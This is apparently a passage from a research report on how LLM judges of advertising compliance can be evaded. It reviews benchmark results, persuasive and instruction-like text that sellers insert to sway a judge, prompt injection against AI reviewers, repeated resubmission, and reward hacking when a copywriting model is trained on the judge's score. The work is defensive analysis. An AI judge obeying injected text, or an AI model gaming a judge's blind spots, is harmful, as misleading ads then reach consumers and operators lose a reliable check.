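The largest direct measurement comes from *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025; updated for a July 2026 conference). The benchmark, EVADE for short, contains 2,833 texts and 13,961 images from Chinese e-commerce platforms in six product categories: body shaping, women's health, height growth, men's health, weight loss and health supplements. The sellers' tactics include typos, characters that sound alike, missing keywords, euphemisms, and cropped or distorted pictures.

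Each model receives a listing and a set of rules that advertising experts helped draw up from Chinese advertising law. For height products, the rules list six types of violation, with sample phrases. These include direct claims of growth, remarks about being short, veiled claims and promises of a precise result. The rules for health supplements list 24 types. Some apply only to a combination, so a listing may mention kidney stones, for example, but may not also promise to clear them. Because the rules name many common euphemisms, the scores are weaker evidence of how a judge would handle a new one.

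Xu and colleagues started with 25,380 texts and 48,000 images. They removed duplicates, grouped similar items and sampled from each group. They then ran models of various sizes on the sample and discarded every item on which all the models agreed, because they considered these simple. This makes the remaining listings harder to judge than ordinary traffic. But models can agree on a wrong answer, so this step would also have discarded any listing that fooled all of them. The benchmark may therefore leave out the most successful evasions.

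Experts labelled the remaining items, and Xu and colleagues compared each label with the answers of three strong models. For texts, these were o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max. They kept a label if it matched all three answers. Otherwise, an expert labelled the item again. If the new label still differed from any model's answer, the final label was the most common answer among five experts.

Xu and colleagues state that the experts never saw the models' answers, but those answers determined which labels were rechecked. An expert who disagreed with the models got another chance to agree, and nobody checked mistakes that an expert shared with all three models. This may have raised those three models' scores a little, though the size of the effect is unknown.

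### Scoring one listing

A listing can break several rules at once, so Xu and colleagues use two scores. If *C* is the set of categories that the model names, *G* the set in the expert label and *N* the number of items:

Full accuracy = (items where *C* = *G*) / *N*

Partial accuracy = (items where *C* and *G* share at least one category) / *N*

Suppose an ad for a drink for adults reads, "No longer the short one in the photo: two inches taller in a month." The line belongs in two categories, remarks about being short and promises of a precise result.

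| Model's answer | Partial | Full | As a pass-or-flag verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark about being short; precise promise | Right | Right | Correct flag |
| Remark about being short | Right | Wrong | Correct flag |
| Veiled claim | Wrong | Wrong | Correct flag |
| No violation | Wrong | Wrong | False pass |

With the third answer, the platform would stop the listing even though the model gets no credit on either score. Every answer that counts as partially right also gives the right pass-or-flag verdict, unless the model names a violation and "no violation" together, a contradiction Xu and colleagues observed in weaker models. Apart from such contradictions, the share of correct pass-or-flag verdicts is at least as high as partial accuracy.

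A model can also raise its partial accuracy by naming more categories. If it named every violation category for the drink listing, its answer would count as partially correct even if it hadn't understood the listing.

### What the models scored

Xu and colleagues tested 26 models, 14 on the texts and 12 on the images. In the main test, each model received only the rules for the relevant product category. The table shows some of the results on texts.

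| Judge | Partial accuracy (%) | Full accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.64 | 25.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.74 | 31.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.48 | 27.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.62 | 20.93 |
| Human experts | 69.34 | 57.03 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest partial accuracy, and GPT-4.1 had the highest full accuracy. On images, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest partial accuracy (58.79%), and GPT-4o had the highest full accuracy (26.96%).

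DeepSeek-R1 named no correct category for 45% of the texts in EVADE. That figure combines violations that the model flagged under the wrong heading, violations that it passed and compliant listings that it flagged. Xu and colleagues don't report these separately, so EVADE doesn't show how often violations get past the model. EVADE also has no plainly worded version of each listing, so there's no way to tell whether the evasive wording changed the verdict or the judge would have missed the claim anyway.

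The human scores come from three experts who labelled the whole set independently. On about 31% of the texts, their answers had no category in common with the final label. Their agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.69 for texts and 0.75 for images. Xu and colleagues call this substantial and take it to dispel concerns about unreliable labels. By a common convention, however, values between about 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. The best model scored 15 percentage points below the experts on partial accuracy and 25 below on full accuracy, but no judge could be expected to get close to 100%.

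Scores also varied widely between products. DeepSeek-R1's partial accuracy was 81% on body shaping, which has the shortest rules, and 35% on health supplements, which has the longest. Part of that difference must come from having to choose among 25 possible answers, including "no violation". On weight loss, its partial accuracy was 79% and its full accuracy was 19%, so it usually found something wrong with these listings but seldom identified the exact set of violations.

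Xu and colleagues also tested three Qwen3 models with and without their reasoning mode, in which a model works through the problem at length before it answers. The mode made little difference to these models' accuracy. Partial accuracy rose by 0.3 and 0.8 points in two of them and fell by 0.9 points in the third, and full accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points in all three.

All 26 models date from 2024 or 2025. Today's best models are much stronger, but nobody appears to have published EVADE scores for them. The results are therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes judges make than of how often current judges would make them.

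### Understanding the claim and missing the rule

Xu and colleagues examined 100 errors from each of several models that read images. In 46 of GPT-4o's errors, the model detected the relevant content but failed to find the rule that covered it. In another 33, it detected the content but misunderstood the rule. Only 4 errors came from hidden or deformed text, and 13 came from information that the seller had deliberately left out or misstated. The two Qwen models each made more errors because of missing or wrong information (26), but about two thirds of their errors still involved finding or applying the rule.

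These counts cover only errors on images, and sorting the errors by cause required judgment. Still, they suggest that disguised spelling is a smaller problem for a language model than it would be for a filter that matches words. In one published example, the name of a cream promises to remove ringworm. A large Qwen model correctly identified the product as being for ringworm and similar skin problems, but it classified the listing as unrelated to any of the rules and passed it, although one rule covered skin complaints.

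Models can also infer too much. Another listing advertises a traditional tonic for men, with a name that suggests vigour and a description that stresses old methods of preparation. Two models flagged it for hinting at a sexual benefit, but the experts had labelled it compliant. Some buyers may well take the same hint. Xu and colleagues didn't ask any consumers, so the labels show what experts think the rules cover, not what shoppers believe after reading the listing.

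In another experiment, one model described each image in words and another applied the rules to the description. GPT-4o alone had a partial accuracy of 59.6% and a full accuracy of 29.1%. When it only wrote the descriptions and GPT-4.1 applied the rules, these rose to 61.7% and 32.8%. Xu and colleagues suspect that training models to read images has weakened their reasoning about text, but GPT-4.1 may just be better at applying rules. With two other models in place of GPT-4.1, partial accuracy still rose by one to two points, while full accuracy fell slightly.

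### Clearer rules, worked examples and templates

Xu and colleagues then combined the rules for all six products into one list of 26 categories and merged those that overlapped. The prompt grew to about 7,000 tokens (the units in which models process text), but GPT-4.1's full accuracy rose from 32% to 54% and its partial accuracy from 53% to 59%. The small Qwen2.5-7B's partial accuracy rose even more, from 38% to 52%. Xu and colleagues conclude that unclear boundaries between categories give models more trouble than long prompts do.

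Some of this gain probably comes from the scoring. In the published examples from the merged test, claims about height seem to come under one category. Suppose the model notices only the remark about being short in the invented drink example. Its answer is only partially right under the separate rules, but it gets full marks under the merged rules because both violations now count as "height". Rescoring the models' original answers with the merged categories could show how much they had really improved, but Xu and colleagues don't report this. They also don't give human scores for the merged test, so GPT-4.1's 54% can't be compared with the experts' 57%.

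Merging the two headings could still be worthwhile for a platform that only needs to pass or flag copy. The judge would no longer have to choose between headings that mean nearly the same thing, and its users would lose little if both violations would have led to the same response.

Xu and colleagues found that adding examples of compliance and breach to the merged rules' definitions had no consistent effect. Partial accuracy rose for 5 of 11 text models and fell for 6. The changes ranged from a gain of 2.2 points for DeepSeek-V3 to a loss of 4.1 for Llama-3.1-8B.

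Examples chosen for the particular listing were more useful. Xu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the texts as a reference collection, and for each remaining text gave the model the most similar reference text. They report significant improvements, although an extended discussion of the results describes the gains with merged rules as modest and highly variable. The method depends on having a relevant example. If a seller invents a new euphemism, the closest text in the collection may be a compliant listing for a similar product.

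In *Structuring Reasoning for Complex Rules Beyond Flat Representations* (2025), Yang, Xu and colleagues, some of whom also built EVADE, had models follow a template instead. The model first judges the listing, then collects evidence on the points the template specifies, checks each against the rules, and reconsiders its first judgment. They report that this raised Qwen-2.5-7B's partial accuracy from 34% to 62%, compared with 61% for the far larger DeepSeek-R1 using ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

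Those overall figures don't match the scores for the six products. Weighted by the number of texts in each category, the small model averages about 39% without the template and 59% with it, which is still a large gain, and DeepSeek-R1 averages 55%. But the comparison with DeepSeek-R1 favours the small model, because Yang and colleagues selected the templates by how well that model did with them on a fifth of the data, and they gave DeepSeek-R1 no template.

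Some of the published examples also raise a doubt about EVADE's labels. The published rule on height claims exempts claims about children. In an example from Yang and colleagues, ordinary reasoning flags the phrase "grow taller", while the template leads the model to notice the exemption and correctly pass the listing. But the mistakes that Xu and colleagues print include two advertisements for children's nutrition products in which the models passed the height claim because it concerned children. One of the models even quoted the exemption. Both advertisements are labelled violations. Either the experts had a reason that isn't in the written rule, or the models were right. Two cases can't show how common this is, but a judge that follows the written rule could be marked wrong for doing so.

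### Other tests of advertising rules

Models do much better when a breach is undisguised. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian health policy, includes a question about a medical practice that wants to quote three patients' reviews on its website. The reviews are genuine, but Australian law bans testimonials in advertisements for regulated health services. Only 12 of 28 models answered correctly without the text of the law, but all 28 did when they were given it. The answer also had to include the maximum fine, so some of the 16 that failed may have known about the ban and missed only the amount. The question doesn't disguise the testimonials, so it tests whether models know the law and can read it.

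Undisclosed influencer advertising is a breach by omission, since the post looks like a personal recommendation and doesn't mention the payment. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) suggests that models detect such posts mainly by their promotional language and style, which are common in training data, rather than by applying the law. Even when given the legal sources, the models often cited irrelevant provisions. If models do rely on these cues, a paid post written in an unpromotional style should be harder to detect.

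Technical language can imply that a claim has medical backing. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined 74 Japanese medical videos on YouTube and found signs that institutional and technical terms may make models more likely to judge a video genuine. The study tested misinformation detection, not compliance with advertising law, and a single person labelled the videos.

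Pictures can break advertising rules too. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, built a benchmark that includes advertising images and rules from the UK's CAP Code. When they gave the rules directly to Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, it found 57.5% of the violations and had an F1 score of 57.1 out of 100. They also built a system in which GPT-5.4 splits each rule in advance into small statements that are either true or false of an image, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Image-analysis tools then supply the evidence for each statement. This system found 69.8% of the violations and had an F1 score of 74.9.

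Those figures imply that the share of correct flags rose from about 57% to about 81%, so much of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. Another method found slightly more of the violations (73.4%), but its F1 was only 57.4 because it raised many more false alarms. Splitting a rule this way suits conditions that someone can point to in an image. It is less clear how it would work for an advertisement that gives a false overall impression even though each part is acceptable.

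Kim and colleagues also show GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Qwen3.5 each wrongly judging an image compliant. Two of the models mishandled the rule's logic, and the other two misjudged what was in the image. These models are far newer than those in EVADE, but four selected examples can't show how often they fail.

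## Text that tries to sway or instruct the judge

Sellers can also add text meant for the judge rather than for consumers. This text might claim that an expert has already approved the advertisement, or pose as an order from whoever runs the judge. Keyword stuffing and evasive wording change the message to readers, if only on the surface, but judge-directed text adds no information about the product, so a promotion that misled consumers before still does. Testers usually find it hardest to confirm that an edited promotion is still misleading. Here that is almost automatic, so they can concentrate on whether the verdict changed.

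Nobody appears to have measured how text aimed at the judge affects its verdicts on promotions. The experiments so far have used maths answers, translations, summaries, computer code and academic papers.

### Why a judge might obey the text it is judging

An LLM reads the operator's instructions, the rule, the exemplars and the seller's promotion as a single sequence of tokens, and it has to infer which parts carry authority. Labels can mark where the promotion begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but nothing guarantees that a model will treat the promotion only as material to assess.

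*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, represents a judge's output as *R* = *P*(*X*, *C*), where *X* is the material under review and *C* is the context, including the instructions and criteria. The model receives both as text, so someone who controls only *X* can write a passage that looks like part of *C*.

Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection when the instruction is in a third party's document. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) identifies a grant application as such a document, because the applicant writes it and wants a particular result. A seller who submits a promotion is in the same position.

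Persuasion and false instructions exploit different weaknesses. Persuasion gives the judge a bad reason for a favourable verdict without changing its task, whereas a false instruction is meant to replace the task. A model that reliably distinguished the operator's words from the seller's could ignore every false instruction and still be open to persuasion, because it has to take the promotion's contents into account.

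### Appeals to authority, majorities and consistency

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of persuasion. The researchers had GPT-4o write deliberately wrong solutions to maths problems from six benchmarks, and people checked the results. The researchers then added seven kinds of persuasive sentence and asked 14 models to score each solution from 0 to 5. The mathematics stayed the same, so any rise in the score was undeserved.

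The table covers four of the judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each technique has 24 results, one for each judge on each benchmark.

| Technique | What the added text does | Scores raised (of 24) | Average rise where raised | GPT-4o scores raised (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Asks for fair treatment in return for effort | 23 | 2.34% | 5 |
| Consistency | Claims that the judge approved similar work before | 22 | 3.55% | 4 |
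| Identity | Links agreement to the judge's role or values | 20 | 2.33% | 2 |
| Authority | Claims that an expert approved the answer | 18 | 2.49% | 1 |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% | 1 |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | 1.41% | 0 |
| Pity | Mentions hardship | 7 | 0.89% | 1 |

These effects are small, and the averages exclude every case in which the score fell. The largest rise was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5's average on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable, but the irrelevant text lowered GPT-4o's scores in 28 of its 42 results and raised them in only 14. Claims of majority support lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, by between 2.6 and 6.5%.

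The choice of judge affected scores more than persuasion did. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o gave wrong solutions an average score of 2.92, while GPT-3.5 gave the same solutions an average of 4.20, both without any persuasive language.

Suppose an appeal raises a judge's compliance score by 8% and the passing threshold is 0.5. Larkmoor's advertisement would rise from 0.20 to about 0.22 and still fail, while a promotion at 0.48 would reach about 0.52 and pass. An increase of this size matters mainly for borderline promotions. Sellers can also combine persuasion techniques. With the smaller Qwen model as judge, the most effective pair, consistency and identity, raised scores by 6 to 11%.

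Appeals to consistency may work partly because the judge can't check them. A judge that handles each promotion separately has no record of its earlier verdicts, so it can't tell whether it approved something similar. The judge also can't check Larkmoor's inserted claim about its clients' capacity for loss, which may help that claim work too.

These judges are now old. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran a wider set of tests on recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without an explanation. Each judge compared two answers, one known to be better, before and after a change that should not have affected the choice. Lukassen and colleagues also sent the original prompts twice so they could subtract chance changes in verdict.

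The typed decision models were more biased than the LLM judges of 2026. Each showed bias in three to eight of the twelve tests, and several favoured an answer when told that most people preferred it. However, this claim appeared outside the two answers, where an advertiser could not normally put it. Hwang and colleagues placed their appeals inside the answers, which is closer to what an advertiser can do.

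Emotional tone had the largest effect. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% because the models penalised the emotional version. A compliance judge that did the same would wrongly flag honest but emotional advertisements, which are common.

Lukassen and colleagues found that most of the tests mainly changed verdicts in which the typed decision model already had low confidence, which again suggests that the danger is greatest near the threshold. They also found that good calibration did not protect a model against bias. This matters to a platform choosing a judge because typed decision models cost about 37 times less to run than the 2026 LLM judges and are meant to give calibrated probabilities.

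A judge should still be open to persuasion. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on hard legal questions from real cases and found that arguments swayed some models more than others. Smaller models that were hard to persuade seemed to have difficulty weighing the competing arguments, while larger ones seemed to resist because they had formed their own view. The study therefore doesn't identify a correct level of persuadability. A good judge ought to change its mind if Larkmoor appealed against a verdict and produced records of how fast it repays customers, but not if it claimed without support that an expert had approved the copy.

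### Text that poses as an instruction

False instructions have produced much larger effects than persuasion, although some of the headline figures should be read with care. The broadest comparison is RobustJudge, a test framework covering 15 attacks, 13 models and eight tasks, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. The attacker, like a seller, can change the submitted text but not the judge's prompt. Li and colleagues list content moderation among the settings where such attacks could occur.

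They began with poor answers that people had checked, each paired with a good reference answer. Eight of the attacks alter the answer in a fixed way, mostly by inserting prepared text, without feedback from the judge. The other seven use an automated search. In the main comparison, which used machine translation, the strongest attack combined several kinds of inserted instruction. It succeeded 94.55% of the time when the judge scored one translation alone, and 51.06% when the judge chose between the poor translation and the reference.

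The first figure does not mean that 94.55% of bad translations got a pass. An attack on a single translation counts as successful when

0.1 × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) − (*q*₁ − *q*₀) > 0

Here *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the judge's scores out of 10 before and after the attack, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are separate measurements of the translation's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term keeps a genuine improvement from counting as manipulation. Any net rise counts as a success, so an attack that raises a score from 2 to 3 without changing the quality succeeds even if a pass requires 7.

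The formula can also record a success when the judge's score doesn't change. Suppose the judge gives a translation 3 out of 10 both with and without the inserted text, but the insertion makes the translation less like the reference, so its measured quality drops from 0.50 to 0.45. The result is 0 + 0.05, which is above zero. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

The 51.06% figure is the share of comparisons, over both orders of presentation, in which the judge failed to choose the reference. It includes mistakes the judge would have made without an attack. A judge choosing at random would fail half the time, so the average result is close to chance.

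The size of the shift is more informative than the success rate. Across seven attacks, the success rate against GPT-5 was 83%, but its scores shifted by an average of only about 1.2 points out of 10 after the correction for quality. For gpt-oss-120B, from the model family that served as Sarkar's main judge, the figures were 92% and about 2.6 points. One kind of inserted instruction moved its scores by 8.6 points, which would carry almost any promotion past a threshold. Reasoning models had no consistent advantage, and the wording of the judge's prompt also made a large difference.

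The failure rate also depended on the task. When judges compared two answers, they failed to choose the reference answer 74% of the time for summaries of code and 70% for summaries of news articles, averaged over three attacks and four judges. For logic, maths and factual recall, the rate was between 28% and 31%. Li and colleagues suggest that clear standards of correctness leave less room for manipulation than partly subjective qualities such as fluency and completeness. If so, false instructions should work better when a judge applies a principle such as "fair, clear and not misleading" than when it checks for an annual rate. But judges may make more mistakes on summaries even without an attack, and these figures don't separate the two explanations.

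*LongPIBench* (2026) avoids that problem by reporting how often a model gives the attacker's intended result without an attack. When reviewing academic papers, six models gave that result in 2 to 4% of cases without an attack and in 77 to 100% with inserted instructions. This measure is closer to a compliance verdict than a rise in score is, because it records whether the attacker got the intended result.

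Code review was harder to manipulate in the same benchmark. The attacker's preferred result occurred in 9 to 26% of cases without an attack and in 29 to 80% with most kinds of inserted instruction. With a false claim of authority, the rate was 87 to 94%. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, an expert's supposed approval moved scores by only a few per cent. The tasks and models differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a claim of authority may be far more effective when used to support an instruction than to recommend an answer.

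PAI-Judge, Alibaba's commercial evaluation service, held up better at first. Li and colleagues submitted a flawed answer to it with five kinds of prepared text, but the scores barely moved until the researchers combined an automated search with other changes. They tested only one answer, and they could not tell what had protected the service because its workings are private.

### Scoring one text or comparing two

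A compliance judge usually assesses one promotion at a time, while many other LLM judges compare two texts and choose the better one. An early experiment suggested that LLM judges are much easier to manipulate when they assess a single text.

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) searched for short phrases that would improve a judge's opinion of any text containing them. They developed the phrases on FlanT5-xl, a small model with 3 billion parameters. A four-word phrase raised the model's average score for the overall quality of a set of news summaries from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. When the model instead compared pairs of summaries, a phrase developed for comparisons raised a summary's average chance of winning from 50% to only 51.3%. These figures are on different scales, but the rankings also indicate that scoring was easier to manipulate than comparison. When the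 model gave absolute scores, nearly every text containing the phrase ranked first among its rivals.

Raina and colleagues attribute the difference to what the phrase has to achieve. In absolute scoring, it only has to present the model with an unfamiliar kind of input that it happens to score highly. In a comparison, the phrase has to make its text look better than the other one, which changes each time. The phrases for absolute scoring also worked on larger models, including GPT-3.5, though with mixed success on summaries. All these models are now several generations old.

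Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* when they rewrote a judge's second-ranked answers to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The changes reversed about 35% of preferences when the judge compared two answers directly, but only 9% when it scored each answer separately.

Their test with equally good answers suggests why. Four open-weight models gave both answers the same absolute score in 85 to 93% of cases. When asked to choose between the answers, the models declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed it. A judge that rarely declares ties has to separate equally good answers by something other than quality, such as a confident tone. Hwang and colleagues' small comparison test fits this account. An appeal to consistency raised the persuasive answers' share of wins from 36 to 42%, while ties fell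 from 23 to 17.5% and the other answers' share of wins hardly changed.

The two findings are compatible because the manipulations differ. Raina and colleagues used phrases that raise the score of any text they appear in, while Tripathi and colleagues used differences in style that matter most when a judge compares two texts. A compliance judge that scores one promotion at a time should therefore be less vulnerable to stylistic tricks than a judge that compares two, but more vulnerable to phrases that raise the score directly.

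The judge can't easily avoid this problem by switching to comparisons, because Larkmoor's advertisement might be clearer than a competitor's and still mislead. An operator could supply a promotion known to comply as a reference point, but the judge would still have to decide whether Larkmoor's was good enough to comply.

### What changes when the text is an advertisement

A compliance judge has a written rule to apply, which should limit how far irrelevant text can sway it. If the rule requires a particular risk warning, an appeal to authority doesn't change whether the copy contains that warning. A principle gives the judge more discretion, so it offers weaker protection. Even a clear rule helps only if the judge relies on it, and Sadhu and colleagues' experiment casts doubt on whether judges do.

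Persuasion is also harder to classify in advertising. A maths answer has no reason to say that most people agree with it, but an investment firm may have a legitimate reason to mention how many customers it has. Larkmoor's "Thousands of people already have" is aimed at consumers, and the judge should assess it because readers may take it as evidence that withdrawals are quick. A judge could be right to lower its score because of this sentence, as GPT-4o tended to do with claims of majority support. The experiments on maths answers can't show whether a judge would treat the sentence as part of the misleading impression or as a reason to trust the firm.

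Text that addresses the judge has no ordinary purpose in an advertisement. Consumers would find it odd, and a staff member or competitor could report it. A seller who puts it in plain view therefore risks losing sales and being caught, and the experiments don't include these risks. These risks discourage sellers only if the judge reads the same text that people see.

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam advertisement with hidden text addressed to an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a deployed checker. AI Productivity wrongly reported that the attempt had worked.

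## Rewriting copy until the judge passes it

Keyword stuffing, evasive wording and judge-directed text work best for a seller who has some idea of what the judge responds to. A marketing team doesn't need that knowledge if it keeps revising its copy until a version passes. But the team can't tell from the verdict whether that version tells readers what they need to know or the judge misread it.

Rewriting copy until a judge passes it is a normal way to use a judge. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) covers judges that choose among candidate texts, give feedback for revision and supply the reward for training a model. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes an e-commerce site that generates its own advertising copy, then checks it with fixed rules and LLM evaluators.

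Suppose the judge objects that Larkmoor calls its product "a calmer home for your savings" although customers could lose everything. The team could explain in the copy that Larkmoor lends the money to two trading companies. Or it could just change "savings" to "money", which takes seconds and seems to answer the objection but leaves readers knowing no more than before. If the judge passes that version, the team may believe it has dealt with the objection.

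### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each variant of a misleading promotion has a 5% chance of a false pass, independently of the others. The judge has to catch every variant, while the seller needs only one to pass. With *n* variants, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 variants this is 1 − 0.36, or about 64%. Fourteen variants give a slightly better than even chance, and 45 give 90%. A language model can easily write that many drafts, which would be tedious for a person.

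Resubmission also helps honest sellers whose copy the judge wrongly flagged. Suppose 1,000 promotions arrive, 40 of them misleading, and the judge passes 85% of compliant promotions and 5% of misleading ones. On the first submission, it passes 816 compliant promotions and 2 misleading ones. If every seller may submit up to 20 independent variants, nearly all 960 compliant promotions pass, along with about 26 misleading ones. The misleading share of passed promotions rises from 0.2% to 2.6%, even though the judge is as accurate on each submission as before.

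Real variants are rarely independent. If all 20 of Larkmoor's drafts leave out the 90-day wait, and the judge reliably looks for withdrawal terms, it will flag all 20 for the same reason. The table shows how much this dependence matters. In each row, the judge passes an average of 5% of misleading promotions at the first attempt.

| Chance of a false pass for each variant | At least one false pass in 20 variants |
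|---|---|
| 5% for every misleading promotion | 64% |
| 10% for half of them, 0 for the rest | 44% |
| 50% for one in ten, 0 for the rest | 10% |
| 100% for one in twenty, 0 for the rest | 5% |

All four judges would get the same result in a test that submits each promotion once, so a low false-pass rate in such a test is weak evidence of how well a judge handles resubmission. Correlated errors also have a drawback for the operator, because if a draft passes due to a lasting blind spot, similar copy for the seller's next product will probably pass too.

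An LLM judge can change its verdict on identical text, a possibility Lukassen and colleagues allowed for in their tests. A seller may therefore occasionally get rejected copy passed by resubmitting it unchanged.

The share of passes that are false also depends on how often the writer's rewrites fix the problem. Suppose one rewrite in ten fixes it, and the judge passes 85% of those and 5% of the others. Each rewrite then has an 8.5% chance of a correct pass and a 4.5% chance of a false one, so about a third of the drafts that pass are still misleading. If only one rewrite in fifty fixes the problem, the share rises to about three quarters.

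### What feedback adds

So far we have assumed that the seller learns nothing from a rejection. If the judge explains its objection, the seller can address it in the next draft, and the chance of a pass should rise. Suppose the first draft has a 5% chance of a false pass and every later one has 10%. The chance of at least one false pass within 20 submissions then rises from 64% to 87%, and ten submissions with feedback give about the same chance as 20 without it.

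The same explanation also helps honest sellers correct their copy. A seller who learns that the judge couldn't find the withdrawal terms may add them. An operator that limits feedback or resubmissions therefore makes these corrections harder too.

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study of content moderation, found that seven leading models missed about 80% of prohibited posts on average after the posts were repeatedly rewritten with feedback. In the category that includes advertising, they missed about 82%.

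An older experiment shows how a judge's scores can diverge from people's opinions during revision. Pan, He and colleagues' *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) used one copy of GPT-3.5 to score and criticise college application essays and another to revise them. The experiment started with 23 essays written by people and ran five rounds of revision. Human readers then scored the essays using the same criteria, without knowing which round each came from.

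The judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The judge and the human raters agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or later got worse. This resembles the difference between rules and principles, since grammar is easier to check item by item than the quality of an idea. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and people did rate its later revisions more highly.

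Pan and colleagues also found that the gap was clear when the judge and the writer were given the same number of earlier rounds, but statistically insignificant when the numbers differed. A third copy of the model scored each essay without the earlier rounds and stayed close to the human readers' scores. A firm that drafts and checks its advertising in one long conversation with a single model may therefore be taking an extra risk. However, these models are several generations old, and the experiment did not involve complying with a rule.

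### Picking the highest score

A copywriting tool can also generate many drafts at once and keep the one with the highest compliance score. Write each score as

*s* = *c* + *e*

where *c* is the score the draft deserves and *e* is the judge's error. The winner will usually be better than average on both. How much of its lead is error depends on how much each part varies between drafts. If both parts follow a normal distribution and are unrelated, the expected share is

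Var(*e*) / (Var(*c*) + Var(*e*))

If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the deserved scores, this comes to 4/5, so when the winner scores 0.30 above average, about 0.24 of that is probably error. The problem is worst when the drafts hardly differ in substance. If all of Larkmoor's drafts leave out the same facts, their deserved scores are nearly equal, and the tool mostly selects for the judge's mistakes.

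*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in safety evaluation, where researchers try to make a chatbot produce harmful answers and an LLM judge decides whether they succeeded. A false positive there is a harmless answer that the judge marks as harmful, and it counts as a successful attack. People labelled more than 6,600 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, so the attacks' apparent success could be compared with their real success.

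The correction multiplies an attack's apparent success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people agree with. For example, a hypothetical attack with 90% apparent success and 30% precision really succeeds 27% of the time, less than the 40% for an attack with 50% apparent success and 80% precision. In one real case from the paper, a method that sampled a very large number of candidates ranked first among those tested before the correction and last after it, because so many of its apparent successes were the judge's errors.

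As the attacks optimised the answers further, the harmfulness that people saw in them stayed largely flat. The judges also tended to fail on the same answers, so a draft that has got past one judge may well get past another. The labelled answers had all fooled or convinced one judge already, so they were harder to judge than a random sample, and the error rates don't carry over to advertising. But the selection effect needs only a judge that makes mistakes and a large supply of candidates.

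### Training a model on the verdict

A firm can also use the judge's score to train the model that writes its copy, which makes the model more likely to write the kind of draft that scored well. Over thousands of promotions, the judge's one-off errors tend to cancel out, but training repeatedly rewards drafts that benefit from a blind spot affecting many promotions. The model can then learn to exploit the blind spot just as it learns to disclose a fee. Researchers call this reward hacking. The trained model's first draft may pass, so the operator would see no suspicious run of resubmissions.

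The closest experiment on advertising comes from Tencent. *R^3* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rewrite the spoken and on-screen text of video advertisements that the platform had rejected. The main reward was for passing the platform's own violation detector. The table gives the share of rewritten advertisements that counted as compliant, for the original Qwen3-8B and the fully trained version.

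| Type of violation | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Specific figures, such as success rates | 69 | 94 |
| Absolute claims, such as "essential for every woman" | 68 | 97 |
| Superlatives, such as "No. 1" | 71 | 99 |
| Misleading exaggeration | 31 | 76 |

The first three types often depend on a word or number that the writer can remove. With misleading exaggeration, someone has to judge whether the description distorts what the product does. It was the hardest type before and after training, but performance on it improved the most.

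Chen and colleagues built the system to help advertisers comply, and much of the improvement may be real. But they report no independent check, by consumers or outside experts, of whether the versions that passed still mislead. The 45-point gain on misleading exaggeration could therefore include both better advertisements and misleading ones that the detector misses. They acknowledge that their system is tuned to one moderation system and a fixed set of rules.

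The reward also included a second LLM judge, which scored whether each rewrite read well and kept the advertiser's intent. A rewrite could get full marks if it preserved the core marketing message and only replaced the offending terms with compliant synonyms. That is harmless when the fault is a stray "No. 1", but one of the examples of misleading exaggeration is a cream said to make its user look 20 years younger instantly. In that case the core message is itself the false promise, and only the violation detector could stop a rewrite that keeps it.

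When Chen and colleagues rewarded only compliance, 90% of the rewrites counted as compliant, compared with 86% under the full reward. But the model changed about 11 sentences per advertisement instead of 7 or 8. In a three-day trial on the live platform, advertisers adopted the full system's rewrites 21% more often than rewrites from a model without this reward training. Advertisers also seem to prefer versions that keep more of what they wanted to say.

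No one seems to have published the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to optimise advertising copy against a compliance judge and then ask consumers what they understood from the versions that passed.

### Rewarding sales

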